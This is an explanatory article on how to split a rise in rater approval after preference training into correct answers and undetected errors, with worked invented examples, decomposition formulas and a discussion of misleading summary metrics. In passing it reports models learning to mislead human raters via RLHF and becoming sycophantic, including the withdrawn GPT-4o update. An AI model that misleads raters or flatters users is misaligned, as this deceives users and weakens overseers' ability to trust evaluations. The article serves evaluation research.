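# Splitting a rise in rater approval after preference training into correct answers and undetected errors

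## Preference training, rater approval and the four kinds of judged answer

Preference training further trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer, or that a model imitating people prefers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because many qualities of a good answer, such as clarity or tact, cannot be written as a formula, while most people can say fairly easily which of two answers they like better. After the training, people usually approve more of the model's answers. Some of that rise may come from answers that are now correct, and some may come from wrong answers that people now fail to catch. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell how much comes from each.

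### How preference training works

RLHF was used for games and simulated robots before it was used for language models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Christiano and colleagues in 2017 had people compare short stretches of behaviour, and used the comparisons to train reward predictors for Atari games and simulated robots. The standard recipe for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it to imitate example answers written by about 40 hired contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. The researchers used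 these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number estimating how well a contractor would like an answer. The last step involved no human judgement. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real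 example. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, since political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer, and the record doesn't include the reason. That answer gave a different name, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and a reward model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn to reward any of these features.

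The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would leave every prediction unchanged. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives", and no point on the scale marks where answers become correct. Lambert (2025) notes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in the data is often just clearer, safer or less incorrect than the one beside it, and that sometimes every answer is wrong.

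Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift away from those of the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used such a penalty when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. One reason was to keep the language model from producing answers unlike any the reward model had learned from.

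Preference training has many variants. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. In AI feedback, another model supplies the preferences. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of post-training, the series of steps that turn a raw language model into a usable one. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a direct check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The analysis below requires only that people have judged answers from the same language model just before preference training (the before model) and just after it (the after model).

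### Correctness, the rater's judgement and the reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that people often conflate when they call a model "better". The first is correctness according to an answer key, which is whatever source the researchers treat as the truth, such as a full test suite or experts with no time limit. A key can contain mistakes, but for now it counts as the truth. The second is the judgement of a rater who has a few minutes and no key. The third is the reward used in training, which is normally an automatic imitation of what raters would say. The paper's experimental evidence is disputed, but the distinction does not depend on it.

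Raters and answer keys disagree quite often, even when the raters are trying. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) built pairs of long factual answers by changing facts in one answer of each pair while trying to keep the style the same, so the unchanged answer was known to be better. Three human annotators called a tie about 18% of the time. When they did choose, they picked the better answer about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that careful readers can miss many factual errors when style offers no clue. The pairs were deliberately hard, with changes that were often not obvious, so the 77% figure doesn't estimate how raters do on everyday questions.

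Raters sometimes judge something other than what researchers intended. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier summarisation project, labellers rated the model's summaries highly while researchers thought them fairly poor. To avoid this in their own project, they gave labellers detailed instructions, shared a chat room with them and constantly checked agreement. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Close supervision can evidently bring labellers' judgements into line with researchers', but both groups could still be wrong, and there may be no answer key for the quality of a summary.

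The reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for the raters. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. That is respectable, since two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. But training searches for answers that score well rather than sampling at random, and some answers score well because the reward model has misjudged them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes the best-known measurement of this effect, by Gao and colleagues in 2023: as training moves a model away from its starting point, true reward rises at first, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then stalls or falls. In those experiments a fixed reward model replaced the human annotators, so "true" reward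 means the score from a simulated rater, and the curve does not show what happens to correctness.

A flaw shared by the raters and the learned reward is harder to notice, because new human ratings will not reveal it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one such flaw mathematically. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward can come to score agreement higher too. Optimising that reward then makes agreement with false beliefs more common whenever agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. The paper contrasts this with rewards that check correctness directly, through unit tests or a proof checker. If those rewards score wrong answers higher, the checker is faulty, whereas a reward learned from preferences can do so because it accurately reflects what raters like.

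OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case in a product. The company had updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, using an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and the company launched it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Within days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. It thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been limiting this tendency. The case shows a developer treating approval as improvement and then changing its mind, but the account gives no count of wrong answers, so it can't be used to measure how far approval diverged from correctness.

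### The two-by-two table

Comparing raters with an answer key requires a yes-or-no judgement on each answer, which preference data do not supply. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but that is a win rate, and a model can win every comparison even if all its answers are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues also assessed truthfulness separately. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, they report invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Labellers made those judgements too, so neither figure would include inventions that no labeller noticed.

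Suppose instead that raters mark each answer "correct" or "incorrect", and that a key does the same. Every answer then falls into one of four groups. Written as shares of all answers, they are:

- a, the correct-approved share
- b, the wrong-approved share
- c, the correct-rejected share
- d, the wrong-rejected share

The four add up to one. An answer in group b is an undetected error: it is wrong, and a rater approved it.

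Correctness, p, is the share of all answers that the key marks correct, so p = a + c. The approval rate, A, is the share of all answers that raters judge correct, so A = a + b. Two further rates measure approval separately for correct and wrong answers. The true approval rate, t, is the share of correct answers that raters approve, or a / p. The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, or b / (1 − p).

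Here is an example with invented numbers. Before training, the model answers half of the questions correctly. Raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, 40 are correct and approved, 10 are correct and rejected, 15 are wrong and approved, and 35 are wrong and rejected. After training, the model answers 60% of the questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Each cell of the table gives the share of all answers before training, then after it.

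| | Raters approve | Raters reject | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key marks correct | a: 40% → 54% | c: 10% → 6% | p: 50% → 60% |
| Key marks wrong | b: 15% → 18% | d: 35% → 22% | 1 − p: 50% → 40% |
| All answers | A: 55% → 72% | 1 − A: 45% → 28% | 100% |

The same approval rates follow from the formula A = pt + (1 − p)f, where A is the share of all answers that raters approve, p is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f is the share of incorrect answers that they approve. Before training, A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. After training, it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.72.

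Approval has risen by 17 percentage points but correctness by only 10, so the gain in correctness cannot explain the whole rise. Raters have also become more likely to approve wrong answers, which looks bad. They have become more likely to approve correct answers too, which is hard to classify because a correct answer that a rater used to reject and now accepts is no truer than before, but is presumably more useful to the reader.

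### What a study needs before it can answer

Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell how much of a rise in approval comes from correct answers and how much from undetected errors. If the developer knows only that approval rose from 55% to 72%, correctness might have stayed at 50% and the true approval rate at 80%, while the false positive rate rose from 30% to 64%. The whole rise would then consist of undetected errors. Alternatively, the true approval rate and the false positive rate might have stayed at 80% and 30%, while correctness rose from 50% to 84%. Both scenarios (invented, like the example) give exactly 55% and 72%, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

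The raters must not see the answer key. If they did, they would approve every correct answer and reject every wrong one, and the researchers would learn nothing about which errors people miss without it. It is also better if raters do not know which model wrote an answer, since those who expect the newer model to be better may judge its answers more leniently.

Both models should answer the same questions. If the after model got easier ones, correctness would rise with no help from training. A different mix of questions would also shift the false positive rate, f, even if the raters and the model's style of answering stayed the same, because a wrong answer is easier to catch when the subject is familiar than when it is obscure. However, when the models share questions, a rater who has already worked through a question may judge it more accurately the second time. Wen and colleagues prevented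 this by letting each rater see a question only once.

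## How to split a rise in approval into its parts

With an answer key, the 17-point rise in the running example can be split into its parts. Counting the approved answers attributes 3 of the 17 points to undetected errors, while the higher false positive rate added 6.75 points. Both figures are exact, but the first measures the total change in approved wrong answers and the second measures only the effect of raters approving a larger share of wrong answers.

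### Counting the approved answers

Every approved answer is either correct or wrong, so A = a + b both before and after training. The change in approval is then

ΔA = Δa + Δb

where Δ stands for the value after training minus the value before. In the example the correct-approved share, a, rises from 40% to 54% and the wrong-approved share, b, from 15% to 18%. Of every 100 answers, raters now approve 14 more correct ones and 3 more wrong ones.

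These are net changes, so the 14 could be 20 questions gained and 6 lost, which only a question-by-question comparison would reveal. The count of undetected errors also combines the effects of how many wrong answers the model gives and how often raters approve them. In the example, wrong answers fell from 50 to 40 in every 100, while the false positive rate rose from 30% to 45%.

A small change in b can therefore result from two large changes that offset each other. Suppose correctness had risen to two thirds instead of 60%, with everything else as in the example. Raters would then have approved 15 wrong answers in every 100 both before and after training, so by this count undetected errors would have contributed nothing to the rise in approval. But the share of wrong answers that raters approve would have risen by half.

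### Separating correctness from the raters' two rates

To pull these influences apart, start from A = pt + (1 − p)f and ask how much each of the three quantities in it contributed. The answer uses averages of the before and after values:

ΔA = Δp × (mean t − mean f) + mean p × Δt + (1 − mean p) × Δf

The first term is the part of the rise that comes from more answers being correct. When a correct answer replaces a wrong one, the chance of approval rises from f to t, so the gain is t − f. Averaged over before and after training, raters approve 85% of correct answers and 37.5% of wrong ones, a gap of 47.5 points. Ten more correct answers in every 100 therefore add 4.75 points to approval. This is less than half of the 10-point rise in correctness because raters would have approved many of the wrong answers anyway and still reject some of the correct ones.

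The true approval rate, t, rose by 10 points and applies to correct answers, which on average make up 55% of the total, so it contributes 5.5 points. The false positive rate, f, rose by 15 points and applies to the other 45%, so it contributes 6.75 points. The three contributions sum to 17 points.

Each contribution also splits between correct and wrong answers, which reconciles the two decompositions. The table gives percentage points of all answers.

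| Source of the change | Correct-approved (a) | Wrong-approved (b) | Approval (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher correctness | +8.5 | −3.75 | +4.75 |
| Higher true approval rate | +5.5 | 0 | +5.5 |
| Higher false positive rate | 0 | +6.75 | +6.75 |
| Total | +14 | +3 | +17 |

The bottom row gives the count, and the right-hand column gives the split by source. They differ on undetected errors, and the column for b explains why. Raters became more willing to approve wrong answers, which added 6.75 points of undetected errors, but there were also fewer wrong answers to approve, which removed 3.75. The net rise is the 3 points in the count.

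Someone who has to rely on approved answers will care more about the bottom row, since an undetected error does the same damage whatever its cause. A researcher who wants to know whether raters have become worse at catching mistakes needs the right-hand column. Both splits are valid, but they are easy to confuse when reported as percentages. For example, in the same data, undetected errors make up 18% of the rise in approval, while the higher false positive rate accounts for 40% of it.

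Percentages are even harder to interpret when a contribution is negative, as it would be if training made raters reject more correct answers. In *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, Das Gupta (1993) splits the fall in South Korea's fertility during the 1960s into contributions from five factors. Three account for 52%, 59% and 35% of the fall, and the other two for minus 40% and minus 6%. Das Gupta advises ignoring negative percentages and working with the underlying amounts.

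### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

The averaged formula comes from demography. A country can have a higher death rate than its neighbour because people of each age die more often there, or because it has a larger share of old people. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a difference between the two explanations. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes the calculation. For each group, the composition part multiplies the difference in population share by the average of the two rates, and the rate part multiplies the difference in rate by the average of the two shares.

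When Kitagawa's method is applied to rater approval, answers replace people, "correct" and "wrong" replace age groups, and approval replaces death. The composition part is then the 4.75 points from correctness, and the rate part is the other 12.25 points, which the formula above splits into separate amounts for correct and wrong answers. Neither Kitagawa nor the later authors wrote about rater approval, so the figures in the running example are new calculations from invented numbers.

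The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published similar methods in 1973, apparently without knowing of Kitagawa's. They used regression to separate the part of a wage gap associated with differences in characteristics such as education from the part associated with differences in how those characteristics are paid. Many recent papers refer to a single "Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder" method. Oaxaca and Sierminska object that the methods coincide only when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is ordinary least squares.

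Rater approval has two possible outcomes, approval or rejection, and the only explanatory variable has two categories. A least-squares regression would give the same split as the arithmetic above, so there is no need to run one. The arithmetic can be done with just the rates and shares, without the individual judgements.

A standard regression has a constant for one category and an added effect for the other, so its split of the 12.25 points from the raters' two rates depends on which category supplies the constant. If wrong answers supply it, the split is 15 for the constant and −2.75 for the added effect of being correct. If correct answers supply it, the split is 10 for the constant and 2.25 for the added effect of being wrong. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, explains that this portion of a detailed decomposition depends on which category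 the analyst leaves out. Giving each category its own rate and dropping the constant, as Oaxaca and Sierminska do, avoids the problem and yields 5.5 for correct answers and 6.75 for wrong ones.

### Which values to use as weights

Using averages in the formula is a choice. It may seem more natural to weight everything by the before-values, since training started there, or by the after-values, since they describe the model people will use. Each choice splits the example as follows, in percentage points.

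| Contribution | Before-values | After-values | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher correctness | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Higher true approval rate | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Higher false positive rate | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| Leftover | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The ranking of the contributions also depends on which values are used. The higher false positive rate is clearly the largest contribution with before-values, but with after-values it only ties with the higher true approval rate. A developer who wanted to play down the false positives could choose the after-values without making an arithmetic error.

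The leftover is the interaction term. With before-values it equals Δp × (Δt − Δf), which in the example is 0.10 × (0.10 − 0.15), or −0.5 points. Before training, a correct answer was 50 points more likely than a wrong one to win approval, so ten more correct answers per hundred would have added 5 points. By the end of training that advantage had shrunk to 45 points, so the extra correct answers added half a point less than the before-values predict. This difference depends on both the change in correctness and the change in the raters' approval rates, so it can't be assigned to either alone. With after-values the interaction has the same size and the opposite sign, as Jann also derives for the regression version.

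Averaging works because the leftover terms have opposite signs. The change in any product xy equals xΔy + yΔx + ΔxΔy when x and y are the before-values, and xΔy + yΔx − ΔxΔy when they are the after-values. The last terms cancel when the two expressions are averaged. Approval is the sum of two such products, pt and (1 − p)f, so its leftover terms cancel too.

Das Gupta demonstrates this on the US birth rate, which fell by 3.536 births per thousand people between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the standard, changes in birth rates within age and sex groups account for 2.940 of the fall and changes in the population's composition for 0.620, which together exceed the actual fall by 0.024. With averages, the amounts are 2.928 and 0.608, which sum to exactly 3.536. Das Gupta sees no reason to privilege 1940, and quotes Kitagawa's argument that the average over the period is the more logical weight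 because "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent".

The same problem has occurred in analyses of death counts. *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups* examined two existing methods for dividing a difference in deaths among population size, age structure and death rates at each age. Each method's results changed with the choice of reference population, because the method divided the interactions between these factors unevenly.

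Averaging gives half the interaction to each side by convention, but doesn't explain it. Kitagawa also offered a three-part version that reports the interaction separately, which readers will prefer if they want to see how far the changes overlapped. In the example the overlap is only half a point, but the interaction is a product of changes, so it grows quickly. If correctness rose by 30 points while the gap between t and f shrank by 30, the interaction would be 9 points, and the even division would matter a good deal.

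Sometimes there is also a good reason to favour one set of values. In wage studies, Oaxaca called the choice an "index number problem". Jann notes that men's pay is the sensible standard if employers underpay women and pay men fairly. The economist Cordelia Reimers proposed the half-and-half average in 1983 for estimating a standard free of discrimination. A developer might similarly ask what approval the after model would have won if raters had kept approving correct and wrong answers at the old rates. The answer is 60%, calculated with the before-values of t and f. Correctness then accounts for 5 of the 17 points and the changed rates for the other 12. Nothing is left over because the changes in the rates are now weighted by the after-values of p. Averages are the better default when there is no such question to answer, but a study should state its weights in either case.

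### An accounting split is not a causal one

If f had stayed at 30% while p and t rose as they did, approval after training would have been 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%, which is 6 points lower than the actual 72%. The 6.75 points attributed to the higher false positive rate are the average of those 6 points and the 7.5 that the before-values give, so they don't measure exactly how much less approval would have risen without the higher rate. Even the 6-point figure assumes that preventing the rise in f would have left p and t as they were. If the developer had prevented it by rewarding a persuasive style less, correct answers might have become less persuasive too, lowering t, and approval would then have risen by even less. Opacic, in *Disparity Analysis*, makes the corresponding distinction for gaps between social groups: the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder method describes how a gap divides up,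 and working out how the gap would change under an intervention is a different task.

The split also doesn't show why the false positive rate rose. The model may have learned to write more convincing wrong answers, raters may have become more lenient about everything, or training may have removed the obvious mistakes and left the ones that are hard to spot. Any of these can produce the same 6.75 points. Das Gupta says that the "effects" in a decomposition need not be causal and that hidden forces may lie behind them. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* applies Kitagawa's method to differences in deaths between women and men, and likewise notes that the method is arithmetic and does not identify a biological or clinical mechanism.

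The change in f includes the effect of any change in the kind of wrong answers that raters see, so it can be misread in the same way as a similar quantity in wage research. Economists often treat the part of a pay gap that measured characteristics do not explain as a measure of discrimination, but Jann points out that it also includes the effect of every relevant difference between the groups that nobody measured.

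### Recovering the four shares from published totals

Both decompositions need the inside of the two-by-two table, and studies often publish only totals. Correctness and approval alone cannot supply it. With the after-values p = 60% and A = 72%, undetected errors could be anything from 12% to 40% of all answers. One further figure settles the matter, and a common one is the evaluation error rate, E: the share of all judgements that disagree with the answer key. A rater can disagree with the key by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one, so

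E = b + c

Subtracting correctness from approval gives a second equation, because the correct-approved share appears in both and drops out:

A − p = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

This difference is the excess approval. Adding the two equations gives 2b, and subtracting one from the other gives 2c. Hence

b = (E + A − p) / 2

c = (E − A + p) / 2

The remaining shares are a = p − c and d = 1 − p − b.

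In the example, the evaluation error rate before training is 15% + 10% = 25%. The formulas give b = (25 + 55 − 50) / 2 = 15% and c = (25 − 55 + 50) / 2 = 10%, which match the known values. After training, the error rate is 18% + 6% = 24%, so b = (24 + 72 − 60) / 2 = 18% and c = (24 − 72 + 60) / 2 = 6%. The averaged decomposition then uses t = a / p and f = b / (1 − p).

The count needs even less. Because the formulas are linear, they hold for changes as well as levels:

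Δb = (ΔE + ΔA − Δp) / 2

In the example, that is (−1 + 17 − 10) / 2 = 3 points. If a study reports only the change in each total and not the levels, readers can still calculate how many of the extra approvals were undetected errors. The averaged decomposition does require levels, because its weights depend on them.

The three totals must describe the same answers, with the same weight on each question. Wen and colleagues over-sampled some kinds of question, but they meet this condition because they reweighted the judgements before computing correctness, approval and evaluation error. Their paper does not contain the recovery formulas, but the formulas can be applied to its totals. Their false positive rate cannot be used as f in the formula for A, because they computed it only on questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training.

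Reported totals are consistent only if the evaluation error rate is at least as large as the difference between approval and correctness, whichever is larger, because none of the four shares can be negative. If a paper reports 72% approval, 60% correctness and a 10% error rate, the difference is 12 points, so at least one of the figures is wrong or comes from a different set of answers.

Rounding can also introduce a sizable error. If a paper rounds each total to the nearest whole percent, each total can be off by up to 0.5 points and b by up to 0.75. The change in b combines two such estimates, so it can be off by up to 1.5 points, and the 3-point rise in the example could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points. If the totals are given to one decimal place, the rounding error in the change is at most 0.15 points.

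## What each summary figure measures and where it misleads

In the running example, the false positive rate rises from 30% to 45% after training, so raters seem to have become much worse at catching errors. But the evaluation error rate falls slightly, from 25% to 24%, and the share of approved answers that are wrong falls from 27.3% to 25%. Undetected errors per 100 questions rise from 15 to 18. All four figures are correct and come from the same judged answers, so a study that published only one could leave readers thinking that evaluation had become worse or better, depending on the figure.

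### Approval rate

The approval rate, A, is the share of the model's answers that raters accept. Developers need it to judge how users will receive a product, and it is the only figure here that requires no answer key. It can mislead because approval can hold steady while correctness falls.

In a second invented example, training lowers correctness from 60% to 50% but makes correct answers easier to recognise, which raises the true approval rate from 80% to 90%. The false positive rate stays at 30%. In every 100 answers, raters approve 48 correct and 12 wrong ones before training, and 45 correct and 15 wrong ones afterwards. Approval is 60% both times, but the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 25%. In the averaged decomposition, lower correctness reduces approval by 5.5 points and the higher true approval rate raises it by the same amount. A developer who tracked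 only approval would see no change, although the model now gets ten more questions wrong in every hundred.

Approval can favour the less accurate of two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, using other language models as judges in place of human raters. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge approved its answers 12.7 points less often than Qwen's, and a second judge 11.5 points less often. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader who trusted them would have been confident that the less accurate model was better. The judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers. They approved its correct answers more often than its wrong ones by 38 and 53 points, compared with only 9 and 18 points for Gemma. The study compared two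 separate models, but the same problem can arise when comparing one model before and after training if raters' approval rates for correct or wrong answers change.

### Excess approval

Excess approval, A − p, measures how far raters overstate the model's accuracy. It matters to anyone who uses approval to estimate accuracy, such as a leaderboard operator. In the running example, it rises from 5 points to 12.

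Excess approval equals b − c, so wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel. In the flat-approval example, before training, raters wrongly approve 12 answers in every 100 and wrongly reject another 12. Their approval rate therefore equals the model's accuracy, even though 24% of their judgements are wrong.

Excess approval can also change when the raters do not. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a formula for the difference, which in the notation used here is

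A − p = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

The excess of approval over accuracy is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are correct but rejected. As a model improves, there are fewer wrong answers to approve and more correct ones to reject. For a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, Lee and colleagues show that approval overstates accuracy when accuracy is below 75% and understates it when accuracy is above 75%. By the same formula, the excess is 10 points for a model that is right half the time and −6 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Someone who saw only those two figures might think the judge had become far stricter.

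*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. The researchers took the most accurate model from each of several companies and used its answers to multiple-choice questions to grade other models. They then measured "accuracy inflation", the same quantity as excess approval. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. A judge approves a wrong answer if it gave the same one, and rejects a correct answer if its own was wrong. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. A model that overtook its judge during training would therefore probably go from positive to negative excess approval, even if the judge did not change.

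### When approval rises faster than correctness

A larger rise in approval than in correctness does not by itself show that raters are being misled, though people often infer this. Wen and colleagues reasonably expect that if RLHF made a model more misleading, approval would rise disproportionately and the evaluation error rate and false positive rate would also rise, but the converse does not follow from the disproportionate rise alone.

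Suppose that correctness stays at 50% and the model learns to explain itself more clearly. Raters now approve 96% of correct answers, up from 80%, and 24% of wrong ones, down from 30%. Approval rises from 55% to 60% with no gain in correctness, so excess approval doubles from 5 to 10 points. Yet the raters have become better at judging both correct and wrong answers. Of every 100 answers, they wrongly approve 12 instead of 15 and wrongly reject 2 instead of 10. The usual inference from higher excess approval is that raters have been misled, but here it rose because they rejected fewer correct answers.

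The inference can also fail in the other direction, because approval need not rise one-for-one with correctness. At the before-values of t and f, a 10-point gain in correctness adds only 5 points of approval. If approval rose by 8 points, the other 3 would have to come from changes in t or f, though a reader might see no cause for concern because approval rose less than correctness. If the true approval rate, t, stayed at 80%, the false positive rate, f, must have risen from 30% to 37.5%.

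The comparison proves that undetected errors per question increased only if excess approval rises by more than the starting value of c, the share of answers that were correct but rejected by raters before training. This is because excess approval can rise only if b rises or c falls, and c cannot fall by more than its starting value. In the running example, excess approval rises by 7 points and c starts at 10%, so the test is inconclusive, even though undetected errors did increase. Anyone who knows c for the before model already has an answer key and judgements to compare with it, and would do better to count the undetected errors directly.

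### Evaluation error rate

The evaluation error rate, E, is a sensible figure for choosing raters or an automatic judge, provided that approving a wrong answer does about as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In the running example, E falls by one percentage point because wrongful rejections drop by 4 in every 100 answers while undetected errors rise by 3.

That fall is not evidence that the raters improved. If they had kept their old rates of 80% and 30% while correctness rose to 60%, the evaluation error rate would have been 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%. With the actual rates of 90% and 45%, it is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 45%, which is also 24%. The figure is therefore the same whether the false positive rate stayed at 30% or rose to 45%.

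Two judges can have similar error rates but make opposite mistakes. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 judgements from each of three language models grading maths answers. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% and never rejected a correct answer. GPT-4o never approved a wrong answer but rejected 10% of the correct ones. If these judges were used to filter answers, Gemma would let some wrong ones through, while GPT-4o would only discard some correct ones.

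When a judge's errors lean one way, they often lean towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, about 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a judge that checked whether answers contained certain required elements. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements as present and rejected only 0.1% of those present. If, hypothetically, nine in ten elements were present, its overall error rate would be only about 1.1%, even though it missed about a tenth of the omissions.

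The mix of correct and wrong answers can also make a useless rater look good. A rater who rejects everything has an error rate equal to the model's correctness, so on hard questions where the model gets only 20% right, that rater is wrong 20% of the time. On the same questions, a careful rater who approves 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones is wrong 28% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one of two judges wins on overall accuracy mainly because only 20% of the test cases are positive. It also reports a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, where the goal was to pick the one that would rank other models most accurately. Choosing by overall accuracy, which is one minus E, picked the best judge 67.5% of the time, compared with 75.2% for a measure that gives positive and negative cases equal weight.

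### False positive rate

The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. It is the only figure here that isolates whether wrong answers have become harder to catch, and the only one that shows the size of that change in the running example.

The false positive rate does not measure how many answers are wrong. If correctness in the running example had risen to 90%, the same 45% rate would have meant 4.5 undetected errors per 100 answers, less than a third of the number before training.

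A rater can also lower its false positive rate by rejecting more of everything. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), the rater is a suite of tests, and the false positive rate is the fraction of incorrect programs that pass them all. Adding machine-generated tests cut the average rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. Some improvement was likely, because extra tests can't let more incorrect programs through. But they can also fail correct programs, and the share of correct programs that passed fell on 134 of the 257 problems given new tests, so f should always appear beside t.

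Researchers also cannot measure f once and reuse it. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that medical researchers generally consider the corresponding rates stable for a given diagnostic test. Preference training changes the wrong answers that raters have to catch, so there is little reason to expect f to be as stable. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting the judges' approvals with a single set of error rates for both models made the estimated gap less accurate. The true gap was +4.8 points, but the correction moved the estimate from −12.7 to −33.0 for one judge and from −11.5 to −21.8 for the other.

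### Share of approved answers that are wrong

b divided by A is the probability that an approved answer is wrong, which is what someone without an answer key wants to know. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, draws the same distinction for medical screening. Sensitivity and specificity describe a test relative to a reference standard, while predictive values are more informative when the test is in use. Sensitivity corresponds to t, specificity to 1 − f, and the predictive value of a positive result to the share of approved answers that are correct.

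Most approved answers can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* considers a condition that affects 1% of people and a screening test that detects 80% of cases, with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 people, the test finds 80 of the 100 who have the condition and wrongly flags 495 of those who don't, so about 86% of the positive results are false. A similar problem would arise if a model answered questions far beyond its ability, because raters would have few correct answers to approve.

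The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied solutions that reach the right final answer by flawed reasoning. Their "false positive rate" is the share of such solutions among all those the automatic grader marked correct. In the running example, a rate defined this way falls from 27.3% to 25% while f rises from 30% to 45%, so two papers could report opposite trends in the "false positive rate" from identical data. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of systems that look for drug side effects, calls the share of positive results that are false the "false discovery rate" and warns that the two terms are not interchangeable. However, Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, thought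 in hindsight that "false-positive rate" might have been a less confusing name for that share. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking their denominators.

The share of approved answers that are wrong can fall while undetected errors become more frequent. This happens in the running example because approved answers increase proportionally faster than the errors among them. Which figure matters depends on how the person uses the model. An editor who keeps asking until they have 100 approved answers gets about 27 wrong ones before training and 25 after. A programmer who asks 100 questions and acts on every approved answer gets 15 wrong ones before and 18 after. The programmer also gets 14 more correct answers, which may or may not be worth the three extra errors.

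This share excludes the answers raters reject. A rater who approved one correct answer out of every hundred answers and rejected the other 99 would score 0%, the best possible score.

### Percentage points and per cent

A false positive rate that rises from 30% to 45% has risen by 15 percentage points, or 50%. Strictly, "the false positive rate rose by 15%" would mean that it rose from 30% to 34.5%, but many authors use this wording to mean percentage points.

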